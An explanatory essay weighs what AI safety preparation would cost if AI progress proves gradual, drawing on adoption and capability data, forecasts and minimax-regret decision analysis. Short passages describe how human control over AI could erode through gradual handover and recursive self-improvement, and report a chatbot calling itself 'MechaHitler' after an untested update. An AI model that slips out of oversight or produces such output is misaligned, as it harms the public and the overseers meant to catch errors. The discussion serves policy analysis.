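# The cost of AI safety preparation if AI progress turns out to be gradual

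## Gradual and discontinuous AI progress, and what preparing for them means

In AI safety, preparation means anything people do now to reduce harm from later AI, including research and testing, rules, restraint on development, defences and public warnings. Many people who want extensive preparation soon fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, and expect it to arrive suddenly. A government that shared this fear might spend billions on alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), license large models, keep AI out of some uses, and tell its citizens that the danger is a few years off. If it did all this and AI turned out by 2045 to be much like electricity, hugely useful but slow to spread and never out of human control, what would the government have lost?

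If AI progress turns out to be gradual, preparing for discontinuous progress will have used money and researchers' time that could have gone to other work. Some patients and firms will have waited longer for useful products. Rules meant for a superintelligence may still bind ordinary software, and the public may have stopped listening to warnings. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, argues that drastic interventions against a hypothetical superintelligence will "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology". Their use of "normal" covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

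If AI progress is gradual, its effects build up over decades, and institutions have time to notice and correct problems. If progress is discontinuous, AI's capabilities jump within months or a few years, faster than institutions can respond. Either path may lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society and the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

### Gradual in what?

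People who call AI progress gradual may be talking about capabilities, which are what the best systems can do in tests. They may also mean adoption, which is how many people and organisations use AI and how heavily, or effects on society, such as changes in employment, output, safety or political power.

A technology's capabilities and their effects can move at very different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David on electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were widespread but their benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

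Slow adoption can still have sudden effects. *AI could displace one in 11 workers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Goldman Sachs's Joseph Briggs that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If that pattern holds, firms could install AI steadily for years with little change in employment, then lay off the workers it replaces in a single recession. A sudden rise in capability can also matter before AI is widely adopted, if its first users are building the next system.

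### The dispute over the speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI research reaches the economy into stages, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Researchers first invent methods, such as large language models, and firms turn those methods into products. People and organisations then decide to use the products, and use spreads further as workplaces, laws and habits change.

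In high-stakes work, safety limits how quickly AI is adopted. "Against Predictive Optimization" lists about 50 applications in which software informs decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as criminal risk scoring. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. More complex models had failed in ways that were hard to foresee. A tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate at predicting sepsis in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, so it had partly learned to detect cases that doctors had already noticed.

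Elsewhere the limit is how fast people reorganise. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers have to adapt their products sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades of slowly widening trials because nobody could safely let them make mistakes at that rate. Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion holds however much progress in methods speeds up, because in their view both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment.

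The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group contends that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals still had no good AI sepsis predictor, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Hardly any of this went through a hospital board or a procurement office. A chatbot is general and takes instructions in plain language, so a doctor can consult it much as she would a colleague. Self-driving cars have been through two decades of trials, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and the group sees no reason why future AI should need more practice than they do.

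Its other argument hardly involves the wider economy, because the adopters that matter most in its scenario are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and have the world's most skilled users, and they already use their own models to build the next ones. The group expects this to become recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. It expects the resulting growth to be continuous but very steep, and compares it to the face of Everest.

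Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger case about ordinary workplaces, where they argue that AI spreads slowly. The figures for doctors and lawyers count anyone who used a chatbot at all, and the work-hours estimate suggests that such counts overstate how much people use AI. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for red flags also still signs the prescription. But slow diffusion does not answer the point about laboratories. It gives people more time to prepare if harm requires wide deployment, but statistics about accountants and retailers are little reassurance if a system could do the damage from inside one company or if someone could steal it.

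### Capabilities in late 2026

The most cited measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR records how long skilled contractors take on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to each agent's success rate. An agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is about 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its chance of success is one half.

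*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold rise over a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Measurement error affects the trend in AI time horizons less than it affects the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI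 time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

The kinds of tasks the trend covers matter more for whether progress counts as gradual. METR's tasks are self-contained, with results a computer can check, and METR warns that most jobs are messier. The November update added some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found evidence of acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics,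 where automatic checking makes training easier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on work inside their own companies. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A fixed 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate, so it would delay the discontinuous world without preventing it. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Four months is a short record, however, and Naam lists critics' objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

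The METR figure does not support the idea that AI capabilities improve gradually, at least for technical work with checkable answers. The question is still open for work that depends on judgment.

### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree by decades. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI ones than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

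The forecasters changed their view because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The forecasters have also erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported that progress on measurable predictions in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Then in the summer of 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer for November.

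Automating AI research need not cause a jump in AI progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that METR's report moved him strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. An explosion requires a loop in which better AI provides more research labour, the added labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces still better AI. These effects must be strong enough in each cycle to keep progress accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could limit how much the added labour increases total research effort, and Davidson calls an explosion far from inevitable.

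A larger panel expects much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions) from April and May 2026. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Lifland and colleagues use a harder milestone, beating top experts, so differences in definition cannot explain why their forecast is earlier.

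These figures are the strongest support for the view that capabilities themselves will advance gradually, but they already look out of date. The panel answered months before METR's November findings. Its median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Despite the long dates they gave, the same experts put a combined 35% chance on AI ranking with agriculture or the rise of humans in its effect on society by 2040, a threshold close to the one for transformative AI.

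### Adoption and effects in late 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks on whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share of US businesses using AI was 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% by early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averages recent surveys and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

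This supports gradual adoption, with some qualifications. At the pace of the past year, half of all US businesses would be using AI in about three years, which is faster than electrification. The rate in health care, where safety should slow adoption most, was 27.6%, above the national average, although the question covers any business function, so a clinic that drafts letters with a chatbot counts. Other measures are higher. More than half of businesses had paid for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But a business that has paid for AI may not have used it within a given two-week period, and neither measure shows how much work the AI does.

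The evidence on how intensively people use AI favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%.

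Effects on society look slower still. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI changed their total employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering "no change" was 94.6% in early 2024 and 95.7% two years later, when far more firms were using AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. This evidence is consistent with gradual progress so far, but it cannot rule out a delayed shock. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs regards the layoff wave as postponed.

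As of late 2026, AI's technical capabilities have not advanced gradually, but its adoption has been mostly gradual and its measurable economic effects have been gradual so far. Someone who prepares for a jump is betting that fast capability gains will eventually speed up adoption and economic effects, or will do harm even while both remain gradual.

### Kinds of preparation

What such a person would pay for varies a great deal, and so do the costs.

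- Technical research looks for ways to understand and steer AI systems. Work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might have exposed the antibiotics problem in Epic's sepsis tool before hospitals relied on it.
- Testing measures what a system can do and how it behaves. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an example, and the redactions show how much testers depend on the company's consent.
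- Rules impose legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, and Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the complaint that such regulation could become a "runaway bureaucracy".
- Restraint means building more slowly or not at all. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause on frontier development, followed by an international agreement.
- Defences limit the damage whatever its cause. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators brought in new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast.
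- Public warnings try to change what voters and officials expect. *AI 2027* told its readers a dated story of superintelligence, and they can check it against the calendar.

The kinds of preparation overlap, since a circuit breaker is also a rule, but their costs differ. A pause could hold back products worth a great deal, while a test mostly takes up the testers' time, so a single estimate of what "preparation" costs would be useless.

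### Harm in a gradual world

Gradual AI progress can still cause harm. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarises the "normal technology" view using the examples of American coal mining and meatpacking, where people were hurt during a period of safety chaos before regulation corrected the problem.

Slow adoption delays misuse less than it delays other harms. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers even if the hospital hasn't adopted AI and AI hasn't shown up in the productivity statistics. He needs a capable model and access to it, so misuse can keep pace with capabilities. Accidents depend more on how much AI is used, but they have already happened at modest levels of use. The sepsis tool is one example. In another, according to the AI Futures Project, the chatbot on Elon Musk's network X declared itself "MechaHitler" after an untested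 update, went offline briefly and soon resumed answering millions of people's questions.

People could also lose control of AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI. That depends on supervisors who understand what they are approving and are in a position to refuse. Firms under competitive pressure might hand over one decision at a time, each for a sensible reason, and check less because checking is slow. After twenty years, few people might be able to do the work unaided or spot an error in it, even though no single handover had looked dangerous. There is much less evidence for this than for accidents. It is mostly argument, plus signs that AI use can spread without any institution deciding to adopt it, as with the doctors who consult ChatGPT.

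Some preparation would therefore be worthwhile even if no jump ever came. But if progress is gradual, a government can often wait, see what goes wrong and act later with better information, so a measure taken today has to be better than waiting as well as better than doing nothing. The chance to act later may never come if progress is discontinuous. A government deciding now does not know which kind of progress to expect, and its advisers disagree about the odds.

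## How to calculate regret when the probabilities are disputed

Advisers who disagree about how likely a jump is can still work out how badly each option would turn out with and without one. The usual measure is regret, which is how much worse a choice does than the best available choice would have done in the world that actually arrives. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a decision rule built on it in 1951. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, apply the idea to a town that wants to develop the shore of a lake but doesn't know how much pollution will turn the water cloudy, perhaps for good. In slightly simplified notation, the regret of an action a in a world x is

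R(a, x) = max V(a′, x) − V(a, x)

V(a, x) is the present value of all the effects of action a in world x, with later years counting for less. The maximum is over all available actions a′. The best action in a world therefore has zero regret there, and every worse action has positive regret.

Regret in this sense is different from the feeling of having made a mistake. Suppose a family buys a fire extinguisher for $50 and never has a fire. Buying nothing would have turned out best, so the purchase has a regret of $50. It was still sensible, because the family did not know whether there would be a fire, and without an extinguisher a fire could have destroyed the kitchen. Similarly, a government that prepared for a jump in AI that never happened would have some regret, but this alone would not show that it had decided badly. It would have decided badly if it had spent far more than the danger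 justified, given the evidence it had.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can do little, pay for a core package of research, testing and defences, or impose drastic restraint that stops most frontier development for years. The table shows what it would lose under each option in a gradual world and in a discontinuous one. The losses are in arbitrary units and are invented only to illustrate the arithmetic.

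| Option | Loss if gradual | Loss if discontinuous | Regret if gradual | Regret if discontinuous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 2 | 100 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Core package | 1 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Drastic restraint | 12 | 40 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Each regret is a loss minus the smallest loss in the same world. The smallest loss is 1 in the gradual world and 40 in the discontinuous one.

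Doing little is worse than the core package in both worlds. Even in the gradual world, it loses slightly more because the core package in this example prevents enough ordinary accidents and misuse to cover its cost. The government can therefore reject doing little without knowing how likely each world is.

Choosing between the core package and drastic restraint is harder. Restraint loses 11 more than the core package if AI progress is gradual, and 20 less if it is discontinuous. Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest possible regret is 11 for restraint, 20 for the core package and 60 for the remaining option, so under this rule we would choose restraint.

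A government willing to use a probability could compare expected losses instead. If the discontinuous world has probability p, the core package has an expected loss of 60p + (1 − p), and restraint has an expected loss of 40p + 12(1 − p). Restraint has the lower expected loss when 20p > 11(1 − p), or when p is above 11/31 (about 35%). Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that comparing expected regrets would lead to the same choice, because it subtracts the same amount from every option's expected loss.

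The two methods can lead to very different choices. If p is 10%, the core package has an expected loss of 6.9 and restraint has an expected loss of 14.8, but restraint is still the choice under minimax regret. It would be the choice even if p were one in a million, because minimax regret doesn't depend on p.

### Adding an option nobody chooses

Suppose an adviser proposes all-out acceleration, in which the government drops its safety rules and subsidises the fastest possible development. This policy produces a net gain of 15 (a loss of −15) in the gradual world and a loss of 110 in the discontinuous world.

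| Option | Regret if gradual | Regret if discontinuous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 17 | 60 | 60 |
| Core package | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Drastic restraint | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| All-out acceleration | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Under minimax regret, the core package is now the best choice. Nobody chose acceleration, and the losses from restraint and the core package are the same as before. Restraint is no longer the best choice because the best possible result in the gradual world improved, which raised restraint's regret there from 11 to 27.

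With expected loss, by contrast, the core package and restraint still switch rank when p is about 35%, whatever other options are on the list. Acceleration would beat both if p were below about 24%, but adding it cannot reverse the order of the other two.

Many decision theorists accept the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a rational choice between two options should not depend on a third that nobody takes. The objection that minimax regret violates this principle goes back to a 1954 paper by Herman Chernoff, according to the economist Charles Manski in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*.

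Someone can exploit this violation in practice. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option has the lowest cost, without a tie, in at least one scenario, then adding a suitable new option can make that option the minimax-regret choice. The new option has a very low cost in that scenario and a high cost in all the others, much like all-out acceleration. In the example, a lobbyist who wanted to defeat restraint would only have to persuade the government that acceleration would bring a net gain of more than 8 in the gradual world. The result would be the same if acceleration lost 10,000 in the discontinuous world instead of 110.

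Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which electricity network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs simply add up. With all three on the list, a planner following the rule chooses only Y. If Z is unavailable, the planner chooses X and Y. Including Z therefore stops X from going ahead, even though the planner never builds Z. A firm that wanted to block a competitor's project would have a reason to submit a proposal like Z.

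Manski defends rules of this kind in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*. He argues that a decision maker wants a reasonable choice from the options actually available and need not care whether it would fit with choices from other, hypothetical lists. In his view, any rule that never picks a dominated option is rational, and maximising expected utility has no special status. He still focuses on minimax regret in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* (2025).

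Another defence is that the list of options affects minimax regret only in limited ways. Anderson and Zachary describe a set of axioms from the economist Jörg Stoye that lead to the rule. One of them is a weaker form of the independence principle. If, for each scenario, some existing option is at least as good as a new one, adding the new option can change the decision only if the planner chooses it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar axiom in extending Stoye's work. The axiom allows acceleration to change the decision because acceleration is the best option in the gradual world.

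This defence is convincing if the new option is real. If acceleration would bring a gain of 15, then a government that chooses restraint in a gradual world gives up 27, and one that had overlooked acceleration was underestimating that loss. But the defence doesn't guard against exaggerated or impossible options, so somebody has to check each proposal before it goes on the list. Anderson and Zachary also consider comparing each option with the median result in a scenario instead of the best, which makes extreme proposals less influential. On the invented figures, the core package does best by this measure with or without acceleration on the list. However, comparison with the median doesn't show how much a government gives up by not making the best choice.

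### Choosing the worst case

Minimax regret also depends on which worlds the analyst includes. A third world, also invented, can be added to the comparison of the three original options. In this world, restraint lets a careless foreign rival take the lead. Doing little and the core package each lose 50 there, and restraint loses 90. Restraint's largest regret is now 40, so the core package wins with a largest regret of 20. An adviser can reverse the decision by describing one more plausible disaster, without giving any evidence that it is likely.

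Adding more scenarios doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a government is choosing an annual research budget, and costs rise steadily on either side of the best budget in each scenario. Anderson and Zachary prove that, for a single quantity like this, at most two scenarios determine the minimax choice if the solution is unique, however many are listed. They conclude that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

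Savage answered the charge of pessimism by arguing that other worst-case rules are far more pessimistic. He called one of them, which minimises the largest possible loss rather than the largest regret, "ultra-pessimistic". In the example, this rule picks restraint, and would still do so if restraint lost 39 in the gradual world, because it compares only the worst losses of 100, 60 and 40. Minimax regret would then reject restraint, which would have a regret of 38 against the core package's 20. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, likewise finds that planning for the worst outcome is often too conservative. Anderson and Zachary tested both rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options. Minimax regret had a slightly lower average loss, at 0.329 compared with 0.343 for minimising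 the largest loss.

The formal axioms don't settle how much attention a disaster deserves either. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that the standard axioms behind worst-case rules allow a decision-maker to ignore a bad scenario if every outcome in it is worse than every outcome elsewhere. The first table meets this condition, since every loss is at least 40 in the discontinuous world and at most 12 in the gradual one. Few people would want to ignore the discontinuous world for that reason, so the case for taking it seriously has to come from evidence about AI.

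Anderson and Zachary offer a compromise in which planners agree on a range of probabilities, then choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected regret within it. Suppose the government's advisers agree only that the discontinuous world has a probability between 5% and 30%. The core package's expected regret is then at most 6 and restraint's is at most 10.5, so the core package has the smaller worst case. If the range is 10% to 60%, the maximums are 12 and 9.9, and restraint is the better choice. This seems better than plain minimax regret because it uses what the advisers know without requiring them to agree on one probability. It doesn't help if some of them refuse to give any range.

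### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making for deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice based on predictions can then undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. Analysts using Robust Decision Making start from proposed plans and look for the conditions under which each would fail. People who disagree about the future may still agree on a plan that does acceptably well across many futures.

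One of its largest applications concerned the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's large dams, and the seven states that share the river began studying whether the supply would last another 50 years.

The first step is to frame the decision. The participants list their goals, the measures they could take and the things they are uncertain about, and choose a model that connects them. In the Colorado study, one goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Another was for at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year, averaged over ten years, to reach the lower part of the basin. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

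Next, analysts simulate many futures. In the river study, they combined historical, prehistoric and projected flows with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. The Bureau's model then simulated the river month by month from 2012 to 2060 for each one.

The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. Under existing management, the lower basin was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. A water manager can compare these thresholds with measured flows, which makes them more useful to her than a forecast of "drier conditions".

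The fourth step is to compare trade-offs. The participants put together four packages of measures such as desalination, reusing wastewater and saving water on farms. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but did less to keep the lake high.

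Finally, the participants revise the plans and test them again. The analysts measured regret as the extra water a plan would have needed each year to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Current management did worst in dry futures, and always carrying out every measure did worst in wet ones. Plans that added measures only when the river or reservoirs fell below a set level were more balanced, though they still led to too little construction in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. The states went ahead with the measures that had the least regret.

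Follow-up work to the Colorado study reintroduced probabilities as thresholds. It estimated that if severely declining supply was around 30% likely, the study's measures would probably not be enough, and the basin would need more radical ones such as water markets. Officials only had to agree on whether the probability was above or below 30%, not on its exact value.

ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise that rebuilds Lempert and Collins's lake model, shows how extreme such a threshold can be. It compares a plan that is best if the lake can tolerate a lot of pollution, as the town's scientific advice suggests, with a much more cautious plan. The cautious plan has a regret of about 8 if the lake is tolerant, while the first plan has a regret of about 293 if the lake is fragile. On these figures, the town should choose the first plan only if it is at least about 97% sure that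 the lake is tolerant.

With more options, the town might not face such a stark choice. Lempert and Collins found that robust strategies may be preferable to the strategy with the best expected result when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options. The invented AI table has too few options. An obvious addition is a core package that tightens to restraint if agreed warning signs appear.

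Some researchers have worked on bringing these methods to AI. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces them to AI governance researchers and proposes simulating how technology and institutions affect each other. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to Robust Decision Making. Neither is comparable to the Colorado study, in which governments used the method to plan real spending.

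A full AI version would be difficult to build. The Colorado analysts had a working model of the river and long records of its flow. Forecasters have models of how quickly AI research might accelerate, but a government would also need to model how a licensing rule or a pause changes the resulting harm, and there is little data for that. Running a model thousands of times with different guesses would show which guesses affect the results, but it could not rule out that the model omits something important, and there are no past AI disasters of the relevant kind to check the model against.

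### Can anyone put a probability on AI risk?

Some critics think planners who use Robust Decision Making give up on probabilities too easily. *Robust decision-making* (2025), a lecture from the same university course, cites James Doss-Gollin and Klaus Keller for the view that planners are not completely ignorant and should combine the beliefs they have. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor take nearly the opposite position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for existential risk, by which they mostly mean human extinction.

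Car insurers estimate probabilities by counting similar past events, but forecasters can't do this for extinction by AI because nothing similar enough has happened. Past animal extinctions and industrial revolutions provide little evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

Forecasters can also derive some probabilities from a theory. For asteroids, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how much damage they do. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

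The remaining option is to trust the personal judgment of forecasters with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is very little evidence of how well someone can forecast rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. This forecaster could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

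Published estimates vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Calling a risk "negligible" is a vague forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean.

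Hickman also points to the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put its probability at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, when some news outlets were still publishing articles saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasting works for wars a few weeks ahead, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor. They accept that forecasting works for geopolitical events, but object that skill at such questions may not carry over to extinction.

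Her point about hidden probabilities is stronger, and the first table illustrates it. A government that accepts the losses in that table and wants the lowest expected loss can choose the core package over restraint only if it thinks the discontinuous world has a probability below about 35%. Its choice depends on that judgment even if it never wrote the number down.

Not every policy implies a probability, however. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, option x costs 4, 3 and 3 in three scenarios, y costs 0, 5 and 2, and z costs 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret picks x, because its worst regret is 4 and the worst regret of both y and z is 5. No set of probabilities could justify this choice by expected cost, because tossing a coin between y and z would cost 2.5, 2.5 and 1 on average, which is less than x in every scenario. Hickman's supporters could reasonably say that this is a reason to distrust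 minimax regret.

People can also reject restraint because they dispute its estimated losses. If restricting AI makes a disaster worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, restraint might lose 70 in the discontinuous world instead of 40. It would then be worse than the core package in both worlds, and therefore at any probability. Much of the disagreement about restraint is about these losses, so better forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability would not resolve it. But the claim that restraint backfires is a prediction about an unprecedented situation, so it needs the same kind of support that Narayanan and Kapoor demand from people who predict extinction.

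Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities is also weaker against forecasts of a jump in AI capabilities than against forecasts of extinction caused by AI. They approve of forecasting milestones, such as results on well-designed tests or effects on the economy, because people can check those forecasts and learn whom to trust. A jump would involve many such milestones, and forecasters have a track record on them, though a mixed one. The damage from a jump, and how much of it each measure would prevent, are much harder to forecast, so the losses in the discontinuous column deserve even more suspicion than p.

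Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and that a number nobody can explain does not provide one. They conclude that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, and that governments should prefer policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The core package passes this test, unlike restraint. But the test covers only the gradual world. A reader commenting on the essay asks whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. People who would suffer from a disaster have not agreed to take that risk either, so it is hard to accept that only restrictions need a justification.

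A government can therefore adopt a measure like the core package without settling the argument about probabilities, provided the measure does better in both worlds than doing little. To justify drastic restraint, it would have to defend a probability, or at least a range, along with its estimates of the damage restraint would prevent. The losses in the gradual column are easier to estimate, because governments have paid for research, delayed products and issued false alarms before.

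## Money, people and computing power spent on safety

Money is the easiest of these losses to count. Philanthropists will give very roughly $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from about $550 million in 2025. Three funders account for about nine tenths of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, may give $1 billion. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may direct $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million.

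These figures are rough. Longview's figure assumes that the organization moves as much money in the second half of the year as in the first, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess at how much of the $1 billion it plans to spend across all its causes will go to safety. Some money is counted twice because large funders give to smaller ones that then make their own grants, and other grants never become public.

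Governments also pay for safety work, mainly through institutes that test models. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes these institutes as small teams that need to grow quickly.

Spending inside the AI companies is harder to find, but Anthropic has disclosed one relevant figure. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI took about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures to help outsiders follow AI companies' work, including how a company divides its computing power.

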